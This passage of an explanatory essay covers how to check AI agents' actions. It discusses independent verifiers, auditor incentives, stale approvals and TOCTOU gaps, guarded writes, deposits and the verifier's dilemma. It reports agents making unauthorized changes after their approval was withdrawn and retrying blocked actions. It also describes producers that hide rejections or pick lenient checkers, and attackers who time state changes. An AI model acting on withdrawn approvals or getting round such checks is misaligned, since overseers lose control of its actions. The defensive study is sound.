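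Sion and April then ran the same tests properly. The same-model verifier found 221 of 230 faults (46 faults in five runs), the other provider's found 200, and the builder's tests found 196. The fresh verifier's advantage grew slightly, to 11 faults against none. But it still blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. Removing all the invalid tests reduced that to 2. A single wrong test can block a program, so even a very low rate of wrong tests can cause many false rejections.

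### Why one pair of models can't settle the question

The experiment gives good evidence that a fresh context helped with these services, but it doesn't show that a second provider is useless. Sion and April compared one model from each provider, so GPT-5.5 may have found fewer faults because it was worse at writing such tests. It may also have done less work, since its arrangement used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with about 126,000 for the same-model arrangement.

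To separate skill from diversity, researchers would need to have each model build programs and verify both its own and the other's. Suppose model X finds 95 percent of the faults in everyone's programs and model Y finds 85 percent. X is the better verifier, whoever built the program. If instead each model finds 95 percent of the faults in the other's programs but only 85 percent in its own, using a verifier from a different provider helps. Sion and April's experiment had only one builder, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

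All 15 of the builder's final programs were correct, so the researchers could test only faults that other people and models had designed. A verifier that shares the builder's misunderstandings would do badly when the builder had misunderstood something, but the builder never did here. Without mistakes in the final programs, the researchers also could not make Ghanem's comparison between a producer's own mistakes and planted ones.

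The average detection rates don't show how well two sets of tests would work together either. The builder and the other provider's verifier both averaged 85.1 percent, but the verifier did better on room booking (91.8 percent to 84.7) and the builder did better on documents and payments, so they can't have found exactly the same faults. Together they would miss about 2 percent of faults if their misses were independent, and about 15 percent if their misses were identical. A shop choosing a second checker should measure how many of the first checker's misses each candidate catches.

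These details explain much of the apparent conflict with the studies of shared errors. Those studies compare wrong answers or scores, and a model's preference for familiar reasoning can directly affect a score. Sion and April's verifiers instead wrote tests, and the program passed or failed when it was run against them. The verifiers therefore had less opportunity to be lenient, particularly in the first stage, before they had seen the program.

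Other evidence suggests that mixing models helps somewhat. Ghanem reports that Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that combining models reduced the correlation between failures. But a vote of five programs achieved less than half the gain in reliability that would have been possible if their failures were independent, and the choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the instructions. So B may gain from using a second provider, but it should test the particular pair of models.

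Ordinary code avoids many of the errors that language models share. For example, a few lines of code can subtract earlier refunds from the price without relying on a language model's output. But as Ghanem notes, such code covers only the faults its programmers planned for. If the shop wrote the wrong rule, adding more checkers that apply it won't help.

Diversity also gives limited protection against a hostile A, which needs only one kind of request that both checkers miss. Ghanem cites experiments by Demontis and colleagues in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others with a similar structure. An attacker who can't see B's second model may therefore be able to test attacks on a similar one.

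### Withholding the producer's account

A designer can make a checker's information more independent without using a second model. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides verification among several instances of one model. One instance decides what a finished task requires. It sees the original task but not the agent's report or work, so the agent can't lower the standard to "the provided tests pass". Other instances propose checks, run them and review the evidence. Ordinary software combines the results into a verdict, and a check that fails to run never counts as a pass.

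The researchers used this system to choose the best of five attempts at each command-line task in a set. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, it picked a successful attempt 30 times, compared with 24 when the same model only scored the records of the attempts. The new system could also inspect files and run programs, so withheld information may not explain the whole difference. The system also received credit when a successful attempt tied for first place, which makes its result look somewhat better than if it had been forced to choose one.

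People can lose their independence in the same way. If a manager reads "A recommends approval" before looking at order 81, the manager's judgment is no longer separate from A's. Ghanem cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to over-rely on a machine's answer when they had to form their own view first. B could show the manager the order and the return record, ask for a decision, and only then reveal A's recommendation.

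### Who controls the checker

A checker with its own information and model can still be ineffective if A's operator manages it. Suppose the checker has a 10 percent chance of approving a bad refund on each attempt, independent of its earlier answers. If A can submit the same refund up to five times and send B only an approval, without the rejections, a bad refund passes with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 percent. A's operator could also choose the most lenient of several checkers or stop one that takes too long.

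Sion and April say that the builder's software should not start, configure or stop the verifier. They also withhold the verifier's test code from the builder, so it can't write a program just to satisfy that code. The builder still learns which input caused a failure and which requirement the program violated. For the refund, B should start the checker itself and receive every verdict directly, including refusals.

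### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Even a checker that the producer doesn't manage may depend on the producer for income. Sion and April point out that a verifier rewarded for passing software has the same incentive as the builder. The strongest evidence about incentives comes from a field experiment with human auditors in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

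Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Under the rules, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But a factory could still look for an auditor who would give it a good report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical factory, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

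The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a proper audit.
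3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a few weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose results were closer to the engineers' received more money, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

To compare the two systems, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old one. There, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

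Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

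Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. Randomly assigning auditors makes it harder for a factory to find a lenient one, but an assigned auditor could still accept a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. Higher fees alone wouldn't help if auditors could keep the money without doing the work. They also found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year improved reporting further.

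If A's operator chooses the checking service, pays for each check and can switch to a competitor, the company that runs the service has a financial reason to approve doubtful refunds, whatever model it uses. The shop could instead choose the service and pay the same amount whether the service approves or refuses a refund. The shop would also need to repeat some of the checks using its own records, and stop using the service if too many approvals turned out to be wrong.

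## Keeping a verdict valid until the action runs

An honest, competent and independent checker can still approve an action that does harm, because something may change before the action runs. A **stale verdict** is one that was right when the checker gave it but no longer holds when the action runs.

### Two payments from one balance

Suppose a shop's account holds $1,000, and the only rule is that the balance must not fall below zero. Agents A and C each ask B to pay $700 to a supplier, and B checks both requests itself.

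| Time | Event | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | B reads the balance for A's request | 1,000 |
| 10:00:01 | B reads the balance for C's request | 1,000 |
| 10:00:02 | B approves A's payment, predicting a balance of 300 | 1,000 |
| 10:00:03 | B approves C's payment, predicting a balance of 300 | 1,000 |
| 10:00:04 | A's payment runs | 300 |
| 10:00:05 | C's payment runs | −400 |

B read the right balance, simulated each payment correctly and applied the right rule. Its verdict on C's payment was correct for one second, until A's payment changed the balance.

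A verdict can go out of date before the action runs, whoever does the check. If the agents check their own requests, their verdicts are already older when they reach B. An outside checker also has to read the balance before the payment, so the balance can change in between. A signed record can be genuine but out of date, as in all ten false messages that Ghosh's protocol accepted. Ethereum's bundlers simulate each operation more than once because an earlier result may no longer hold.

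Two requests can also conflict without touching the same account. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. One agent transfers 1 credit from Alice's account while another transfers 1 from Bob's. Each transfer is within the limit when the system checks it, but together they bring the total to 11. A system that looked only for two writes to the same account would miss this conflict.

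These conflicts can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause one on purpose. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a theft in which a phishing site offered a cryptocurrency user a small payment. The user's wallet simulated the transaction and showed a tiny amount of ether coming in. The attackers then changed the state of the contract, the program on the blockchain that the transaction would call. About 30 seconds later, the user signed the transaction, which took 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000.

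### How often agents leave a gap

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench to look for it in agents' plans. The benchmark has 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and chat settings, each requiring at least two tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong labelled 56 of the tasks vulnerable because one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it not having changed. The labels identify tasks where a change could do harm but don't measure how often that would happen.

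They tried three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model reworded the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the plan.** GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and listed risky pairs, and a monitor stopped the agent before it completed one. This detected 25 percent of the vulnerable reference plans but only 14 percent of the vulnerable plans that the agent wrote itself.
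- **Fusing tools.** The software joined each risky pair into one tool, so that the model no longer paused to think between the two calls.

With all three in use, the average gap between the calls fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, and the share of runs with a flaw fell from 12 to 8 percent. The 12 percent seems inconsistent with the hand labels, which marked 55 of the 66 plans as vulnerable. A monitor that detects 14 percent of those 55 plans would flag about 8, which is 12 percent of 66. The starting figure may therefore count only the flaws the monitor detected, in which case most of the flaws were still there at the end.

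Shortening the gap still helps against accidental changes. If relevant changes arrive at random, once a minute on average, the chance that at least one falls in a gap of *w* seconds is 1 − *e*<sup>−*w*/60</sup>. This is about 2.9 percent for 1.77 seconds and 0.13 percent for 0.08 seconds. The formula doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose when to make the change.

Little research addressed this problem until recently. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found only two devoted mainly to it. Rashidi argues that the underlying mistake is more common than this count suggests, because many systems check a permission once and never recheck it. For example, a plug-in may keep a user's approval indefinitely.

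One of the two papers is Lilienthal and Hong's. The other, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source agents that use web browsers. These agents look at a page and then plan for several seconds, during which the page can change. An advertisement may cover the button the agent is about to click, a ticket's price may rise from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600, or a one-time password may expire. All ten agents failed both when a price or similar value changed and when a time limit expired. Three handled layout changes because they select a specific page element instead of clicking at a screen position.

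More capable models don't reliably detect such changes either. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, told agents that they could make a change only while their approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the service withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With timely notice, the numbers fell to 1 and 0.

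When the agents instead had a tool for looking up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol made 2 unauthorized changes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 22. GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool after the status changed in 34 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in only 12. Even an agent that always checks the status can miss a withdrawn approval, because someone may withdraw it just after the last check. The party that carries out the action therefore has to handle stale verdicts itself.

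### Five remedies, from weakest to strongest

The table shows how five remedies would handle C's request for 700 dollars, given that A's payment reduces the balance to 300. The last column covers the case where C asks for only 200, which B should pay.

| Remedy | C asks for 700 | C asks for 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Show the age of the result | Paid, unless somebody objects | Paid |
| Check again just before paying | Refused, unless A's payment falls between the second check and C's payment | Paid |
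| Bind the verdict to the exact payment and the account's version | Refused | Refused until B checks again |
| Pay only if the resulting balance matches the prediction | Refused | Refused until B checks again |
| Enforce the rule in the step that pays | Refused | Paid |

### Showing the age of the result

Scam Sniffer suggests that wallets show the time and block number of each simulation and warn the user when the result is too old. This takes almost no extra work and blocks no good payments. But the state can still change between the simulation and the payment, and somebody has to set the age limit based on how quickly that can happen. B's verdict on C's payment was out of date within a second. In the wallet theft, a warning set to appear after several minutes might never have appeared.

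### Checking again just before the action

Scam Sniffer also recommends repeating the simulation before a critical step. Jiang and colleagues built a similar check for browser agents. Their software records changes to the page while the model plans, then inspects the record just before the agent clicks. If it finds a relevant change, it cancels the click and alerts the user.

They added this check to one of the ten agents and ran each of 14 test cases ten times. A changing page caused a failure in every case without the check and in none with it. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages might change made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, but it can also stop the agent over harmless updates, such as a new advertisement.

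About 0.13 seconds remain between the check and the click, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to act within this interval, because planning times vary and the attacker can't see when planning ends. That argument is reasonable for a web page but less reassuring when many agents share an account, since their actions can conflict by accident.

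In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a change falls between the recheck and the write. They used a database with 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. In one experiment, a second program always made its change in that gap, and the result was unsafe in 45.5 percent of trials, the same rate as with no check. When the timing was left to chance, the recheck allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2 percent of attempts in any setting, while unchecked writes were unsafe in 66 percent of attempts in one busy setting. Rechecking therefore protects well against most accidents but poorly against somebody who can time the change.

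### Binding the verdict to the action and the state

B can make its approval valid only for one payment and one version of the account. The verdict contains the account's version number, say 12, and a digest of the payment instruction. The database compares both with the current values in the same indivisible operation that makes the payment, so nothing can change in between. A's payment moves the account to version 13, so C's approval for version 12 is no longer valid.

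Sfiris uses three hashes for this purpose in the shop software described earlier. One covers the facts behind a decision, another covers the result, and the third links the two. In the synthetic tests, the software stopped all seven decisions that had become outdated, for example because a price had changed or an item had sold out. The system that owns the data must still make a final check.

The digest has to cover everything that determines what the action does. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for faults since fixed. In 12 of them, nothing had changed after the approval, but the product could do something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the user never saw. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have invalidated it. For example, an OpenClaw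 user could approve the command `sh ./script.sh`, and somebody could rewrite the script before it ran. A digest of the command alone would still match, so the digest needs to include the script's contents.

The version number also has to come from the software that read the state, not from the agent. Zheng and colleagues tested both sources by replaying 3,456 proposals from three small language models. When the check used the version written in the proposal, 4.9 percent of the replayed decisions ended in an unsafe write. When it used the version recorded by the software, none did. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7 percent of its proposals. If it read version 17 but wrote 18, and a harmful change then moved the record to 18, the check passed even though the proposal was based on version 17.

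A version check can also stop actions that are still safe. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to publish a snapshot of some data that has passed validation. Somebody then adds an audit note to the record, which raises the version number, so the check blocks the agent even though the snapshot is still valid. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, the version check blocked the action 80 percent of the time. A stricter check, which reacted to any change in the whole system, blocked it every time. The researchers chose the mix of changes, so these percentages aren't estimates for a real system, but they show that a version check can block many safe actions when many parties write to the same record.

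Some harmful changes don't alter the version. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that prepares to deploy a program and then loses its only approval. The program and its destination are unchanged, so a check of their versions still passes, and the approval has to be checked separately.

Checking each fact separately isn't enough either. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still active. A checker that requires any active approval and any evidence about version 8 can combine approval 3 with evidence from approval 4. Both pieces are genuine and current, yet no active approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro proposes labeling every piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to and requiring a complete set from a single approval.

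### Making the action conditional on its predicted effects

B can also send the payment with a condition attached, such as "pay only if the balance afterwards is 300". C's payment would leave −400, so it fails. In the wallet theft, the preview had shown the user's balance rising. A transaction that could take effect only if the balance rose would have failed too, even though neither the user nor the wallet knew which part of the contract's state had changed.

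*TomasuLLM* (2026) applies this idea to agents that save time by running tools early in a sandbox. The system keeps an early result only if the agent still proposes the same action, the data the tool read is unchanged, the tool's output is still valid, and the tool's effects can still take place as recorded. In one example, a tool had read a source file that later changed, so the system discarded the result and ran the tool again.

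The main drawback is that the system must be able to hold back or undo the effects until it has compared them with the prediction. A sandbox, a database or a blockchain can do this, but an email server can't take back a message. Stale results also require a second run. *TomasuLLM* assumes that a tool's behaviour depends only on what it read and that the record of those reads is complete. A tool that read the clock without recording that read could behave differently the second time.

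The condition protects only the effects it mentions, so a condition on the balance doesn't restrict who receives the money. An exact prediction is also often stricter than the rule. If B predicts that C's 200-dollar payment will leave a balance of 800, but A's payment runs first and the balance would instead be 100, C's payment fails even though the account has enough money. B could loosen the condition to "at least zero", which is the rule itself.

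### Enforcing the rule in the step that pays

The strongest remedy is to make the check and the payment one operation. B tells the database to subtract 700 dollars if the balance is at least 700, and the balance can't change between the check and the subtraction. A's payment succeeds and leaves 300 dollars. C's payment then fails because 300 is less than 700, even if B approved it earlier. A request for 200 would still succeed.

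Zheng and colleagues tested writes of this kind on the same database. They recorded no unsafe writes under the conditions they had declared, and the check blocked none of the 1,600 harmless changes. With the check, 74.4 percent of all scripted actions completed safely, compared with 38.1 percent with the version check. A guarded write took about 0.19 milliseconds and an unguarded one 0.22, so the check added practically no time.

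The rule can still miss hazards that it doesn't mention. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside their declared conditions, such as an expired approval or an exhausted quota, and all five got through in every trial. The version check stopped three of them because those changes happened to alter the record's version. A designer who isn't sure that the rule is complete may therefore prefer a version check for rare and serious actions, and accept that it will refuse some good ones.

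The rule may also depend on data outside the record that the action changes. One of the five hazards was deleting a file that another job had just begun to use. The new use was recorded in a separate table, not in the file's own record, so the researchers made the delete command search that table. This worked if the other job had finished recording its use before the deletion began. But when the two overlapped, the command could search a snapshot of the table taken before the new entry, and all 100 deletions were unsafe.

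The repair made both programs take the same lock before doing anything. The deletion program then waited for the other program, found the new entry and stopped in all 100 trials. The lock raised the typical time for a deletion from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. It also required a change to the other program, which a designer can make only if the same organisation controls both.

### When the approval and the payment are in different systems

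B often can't put everything into one operation, because one company's software holds the approval and another's moves the money. Santos-Grueiro connects two such services with a reservation:

1. The approval service confirms that the approval is active and issues a reservation for one exact action on one version of the data. The reservation works once and expires after a set time.
2. The service that acts checks the reservation and uses it up in the same operation that makes the change.

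If somebody withdraws the approval after the first step, the reservation still works until it expires. If the reservation has a lifetime of τ and the two clocks are each wrong by at most ε, the delay between issuing it and using it can't exceed τ + 2ε. For a lifetime of one second and clock errors of at most a millisecond, the limit is 1.002 seconds.

A shorter lifetime reduces this exposure but causes more good actions to fail. In one test with 16 workers sharing a single client program, almost no action finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, because the typical delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own program cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95 percent of the actions then finished in time, but only when the workers changed different records. When all 16 tried to change the same record, the first succeeded and the other 15 failed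 because the record's version had changed.

If a card processor doesn't accept reservations, B can set aside the money in its own ledger before it calls the processor, and enforce the rule in that same step. A's request reduces the available balance from 1,000 dollars to 300, so C's request fails before B contacts the processor.

B's software could also pay twice if it crashes after sending a payment but before recording it, and then restarts. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) handles this by recording each authorization as issued, prepared or committed. Before calling the outside tool, the software marks the authorization as prepared, which only one request can do, and creates a key for the call. The tool returns the key with its receipt, and the software then marks the authorization as committed. After a crash, the software continues with the same key. B can revoke an authorization only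 before the software marks it as prepared.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues take a stricter approach in *Agenra*, where each approval covers one exact call. The monitor uses up the approval before it calls the tool and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, so a manager has to approve the payment again after an ordinary network fault.

### Approvals that take an hour

Waiting for a person's approval makes the gap between the check and the action much longer. Suppose B needs a manager's consent for A's payment of 700 dollars, and the manager answers an hour later. B can reserve the 700 dollars while it waits, which keeps the money available if the manager approves but prevents C from using money that A may never need. Or B can leave the money unreserved and apply the rule again when the manager answers. B may then have to refuse a payment that the manager approved, because C's payment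 went through in the meantime.

Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, supports both methods and lets unrelated requests proceed. When it rechecks, it uses the current time, so a daily limit includes everything the team spent while the manager was deciding. Rechecking is usually better for a small payment that B can easily propose again. A reservation makes more sense when the manager's time is scarce or a late refusal would break a promise to a supplier.

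### What to tell the agent after a refusal

An agent can respond to a refusal by trying the same action again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models 1,839 blocked actions that were no longer safe and varied the information in the block notice. When the notice contained only a version-change message and a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried 48.2 percent of the time. With current data instead, they retried 26.6 percent of the time. Adding that a required condition had failed lowered the rate to 5.2 percent, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6 percent.

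The guard would block these repeated attempts anyway, but each one uses time and compute. So after refusing C's payment, B should tell C that the balance is 300 dollars and the payment needs 700. If C might be hostile, B has to weigh this benefit against the risk of revealing its limits.

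## Deciding how much to check and who bears the loss

A database can check a balance in the same step as a payment with almost no extra work. A manager's review takes more work, and any check that rejects valid refunds loses the shop customers. B therefore needs a way to decide which requests are worth checking. That choice depends on whether A is mistaken or hostile, and on who loses the money when a bad refund gets through.

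### When a check pays for itself

Suppose A is buggy and a share *p* of its requests are bad. B's check detects a share *d* of the bad ones, and each bad request that B executes costs *L*, so the check saves *pdL* per request on average. Running it costs *c*. It also refuses a share *f* of the good requests, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, and each false rejection costs *F* in staff time and lost custom. Checking pays if

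*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fF*

Suppose 1 percent of requests are bad, and the check costs 10 cents, detects 90 percent of bad requests, and refuses 2 percent of good ones, with each such refusal costing 40 dollars. The expected cost of checking a request is then 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.892 dollars, and the expected loss it prevents is 0.009*L*, where *L* is the loss from a bad request. Checking therefore pays when *L* is more than about 99 dollars. B should check the 120-dollar refund on order 81, but would lose money on average by checking 60-dollar refunds.

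False rejections account for 79 of the 89 cents. A free check would lower the threshold only to 88 dollars, while halving the false rejections would lower it to 55 dollars. A shop may therefore do better with a more expensive check that refuses fewer good customers.

A second check has to recover its cost by catching errors that the first one missed. After the first check, only about one in 970 of the remaining requests is bad. If the second check has the same costs as the first and detects 90 percent of those bad requests, it is worth running only when a bad request would cause a loss of more than about 970 dollars. If it detects only half of them because it tends to miss the same cases as the first, the threshold rises to about 1,750 dollars.

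B has to estimate *p*. If the true share of bad requests is 0.5 percent instead of 1, the threshold doubles to about 199 dollars. B learns about bad requests mainly by checking, so it should keep checking a random sample of small refunds, at a small loss, to find out whether A has become less reliable.

### Refusing without a check

B can also refuse a request without checking it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, consider an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago. The agent can send routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and decline if it can't. They prove that if a check is easy enough but sometimes wrong, the best choice shifts from proceeding to checking to refusing outright as the stakes rise. At very high stakes, even a favourable result from an imperfect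 check leaves too much risk.

With the same numbers as before, refusing every request costs 0.99 × 40 = 39.60 dollars per request. Checking costs 0.892 dollars per request, plus 0.001*L* for the bad requests that the check misses. Once *L*, the loss from a bad request, exceeds about 38,700 dollars, B does better to refuse all such requests than to rely on this check. In practice, refusing a good request of that size would probably cost far more than 40 dollars, so the threshold would be higher. B would also look for a better check before refusing them all.

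A check is worth running only if its result could change B's decision. Wang and colleagues built software that chooses checks on this basis. In ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, it spent 33.9 percent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither approved an action that the researchers counted as harmful at that stage. In a second environment, a simpler version saved 21.3 percent but completed slightly fewer tasks.

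The stakes can also determine what kind of check to use. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying on reputation for low-risk tasks, sending test requests for riskier ones, and requiring cryptographic evidence when an action could do serious harm. The paper's support for this proposal is a simplified simulation.

### Random checks and deposits

These calculations don't work for a hostile A, because A chooses *p*. A can request a thousand honest refunds of 20 dollars, wait until B relaxes its checks, and then request one of 5,000 dollars, so a low past error rate may be part of the plan. B can instead work out how often it must check so that A loses money by cheating.

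Suppose A gains *G* from each bad request that goes through and has lodged a deposit *D*, which it forfeits if B catches it. B checks a random share *q* of requests before paying, and the check detects a share *d* of the bad ones. B then catches a bad request with probability *qd*, and A's average profit from cheating is

(1 − *qd*)*G* − *qdD*

This is negative if

*q* > *G* / [*d*(*G* + *D*)]

For a gain of 5,000 dollars and a detection rate of 90 percent, the results are as follows.

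| Deposit | Share of requests that B must check |
|---|---|
| 45,000 dollars | 11% |
| 5,000 dollars | 56% |
| None | 111%, which is impossible |

Without a deposit, A loses nothing when B catches it cheating. Cheating then pays even if B checks every request, because one bad request in ten passes the check. If B checks every request, a deposit of about 560 dollars is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

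Random checks work only if several conditions hold, including that A can't tell in advance which requests B will check. In Gujarat, the engineers who repeated a random 20 percent of auditors' measurements came without warning for a similar reason.

B must check before it pays, or be able to recover the money. If A keeps the 5,000 dollars even when B catches A, the required share becomes *G*/(*dD*), which is 12 percent with the larger deposit. With the smaller deposit, no amount of checking is enough.

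The deposit must also cover everything A could take before B reacts. Suppose B checks 12 percent of requests and holds 45,000 dollars. A loses 400 dollars on average by sending one bad request. But if A sends 20 bad requests at once and B pays those that pass before seizing the deposit, A makes an average profit of about 49,000 dollars. B can prevent this by limiting the total value of the requests it handles at one time.

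No deposit will deter A from a kind of request that the check always misses, because *d* is then zero.

The deposit deters cheating only if it belongs to whoever decides to cheat. If an outsider takes over A with a planted instruction, A's operator loses the deposit and the outsider keeps the refund. The deposit then doesn't deter the outsider, though it does give the operator a reason to protect A.

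B needs stronger proof to seize a deposit than to refuse a request. If B checked only 11 percent of requests, wrongly rejected 2 percent of the valid ones it checked, and seized 45,000 dollars after every failed check, an honest A would lose about 100 dollars per request on average, and few honest producers would accept those terms.

### The verifier's dilemma

So far, B has been checking on its own behalf. If B relies on outsiders to check, it has to give them a reason to do the work. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, set out a problem that Luu and others named the verifier's dilemma in 2015:

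1. If a system deters cheating, no rational producer cheats.
2. If nobody cheats and checking costs something, a checker does best to report "success" without looking.
3. If every checker does this, the system no longer deters cheating.

Suppose an outside checker spends 10 cents per request, catches 90 percent of bad requests and earns 100 dollars for each one it catches. Checking pays only if more than one request in 900 is bad. If A cheats less often than that, the checker saves money by stopping, and A can then cheat more. A larger reward lowers this threshold but cannot reduce it to zero.

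Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this for settings where checkers report only success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking has a cost. Under any scheme of rewards and penalties, if the producer and the checkers are all honest all the time, at least one of them could gain by changing their own behaviour alone.

Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) examined a real case in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*. Ethereum then relied on miners, who competed to add blocks and were supposed to verify one another's work, but earned nothing for doing so. Verification took time they could have spent competing for rewards.

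B can avoid this dilemma for its own checks by committing to them in advance. If its payment software checks a random 12 percent of requests and nobody can switch this off to save money, the checks will continue even when most of them find nothing. An outsider who could stop checking without being noticed needs some other incentive to continue.

### Planted errors and attention tests

One remedy is for B to plant requests it knows are bad. Suppose B plants one in every 50 requests and pays the checker 6 dollars for each one it finds. At a detection rate of 90 percent, the checker earns 0.02 × 0.9 × 6 = 0.108 dollars per request, slightly more than the 0.10 dollars it spends on checking. Checking is then profitable even if A never cheats. B must never execute a planted request. The planted requests must also resemble real ones, or the checker can look only for the planted ones.

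This requires somebody who knows the right answers. Zhao and colleagues consider blockchains where nobody does, and propose paying each checker according to how its report compares with the others'. If the other checkers are honest, a checker that reports without looking can't expect to profit.

Optimistic rollups let a result stand unless somebody disproves it. They are especially exposed to lazy checkers because months may pass without a fraud. Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes testing the validators, who are supposed to recompute the results. Each result includes a state root, the top hash of a Merkle tree. From time to time, a program on the main chain picks a validator at random, and the validator must supply the two hashes that combine to produce that root before a deadline. A validator that misses the deadline loses part of its deposit. If the validator's hashes don't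 produce the root, either the validator or the party that posted the result is wrong, and a dispute begins.

In Lee's model, penalties under $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1 percent of periods are enough to keep everyone honest. The model assumes that validators are alike and respond only to money. A lazy validator could also pass the test by copying the two hashes from a diligent one instead of computing them.

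### Finding the first disputed step

B may need the result of a computation that is too large for B to repeat. Suppose two accounting services each calculate the commission the shop owes on a million sales, and their answers differ. B can't rerun the whole calculation to find out which is right, and a vote between the two services would be tied.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed how a weak client can find the right answer as long as one server is honest. The method is called refereed delegation. If two services start from the same data, follow the same steps and end with different results, there must be a first step at which they diverge. B finds it by a search:

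1. Each service sends B a hash of its complete state at the end.
2. B asks for the hashes after step 500,000. If they match, the services diverged in the second half. If they differ, the services diverged in the first half.
3. B keeps halving the range. After about 20 rounds, it has found a step where the services agree on the starting state and disagree on the result.
4. The services supply the data used in that step, with proofs that the data match the agreed hash. B runs the single step and rejects the service that got it wrong.

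A dishonest service can't avoid being caught by lying during the search, because the honest service has the right result for whichever step the search ends on. Refereed delegation therefore needs only one honest service, while a majority vote among three fails if two collude. But if all the services give the same wrong answer, whether through collusion or a shared fault, no dispute begins and B accepts that answer.

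*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training and running neural networks. When two companies disagree about a training run, the referee finds the training step where they diverged, then the single operation within it. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The companies save their progress at intervals and recompute only the disputed stretch in more detail. With 20 saved points at each level, they repeat less than 6 percent of the training.

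Because a rounding difference could make an honest company look dishonest, Arun and colleagues wrote routines that always add numbers in the same order. These slowed a small Llama model by about 60 percent. Since at least two companies do all the work, the total computing is at least twice that of one run. Arun and colleagues estimated that it would stay below ten times, while a cryptographic proof of the same run would take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the run itself.

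### Optimistic and validity rollups

Rollups use both approaches on a large scale. An optimistic rollup can settle challenges with a search of this kind. A validity rollup instead posts a cryptographic proof that its results follow from the transactions, and the main chain checks the proof before accepting the results.

| | Optimistic rollup | Validity rollup |
|---|---|---|
| What users must trust | At least one capable party recomputes the results and can get a challenge onto the chain in time | The proof system and the software that implements it |
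| Delay before the result is final | About a week | The time needed to produce and check a proof |
| Main cost | Watchers repeat the computation, and money waits | Someone produces a proof for every batch, honest or not |

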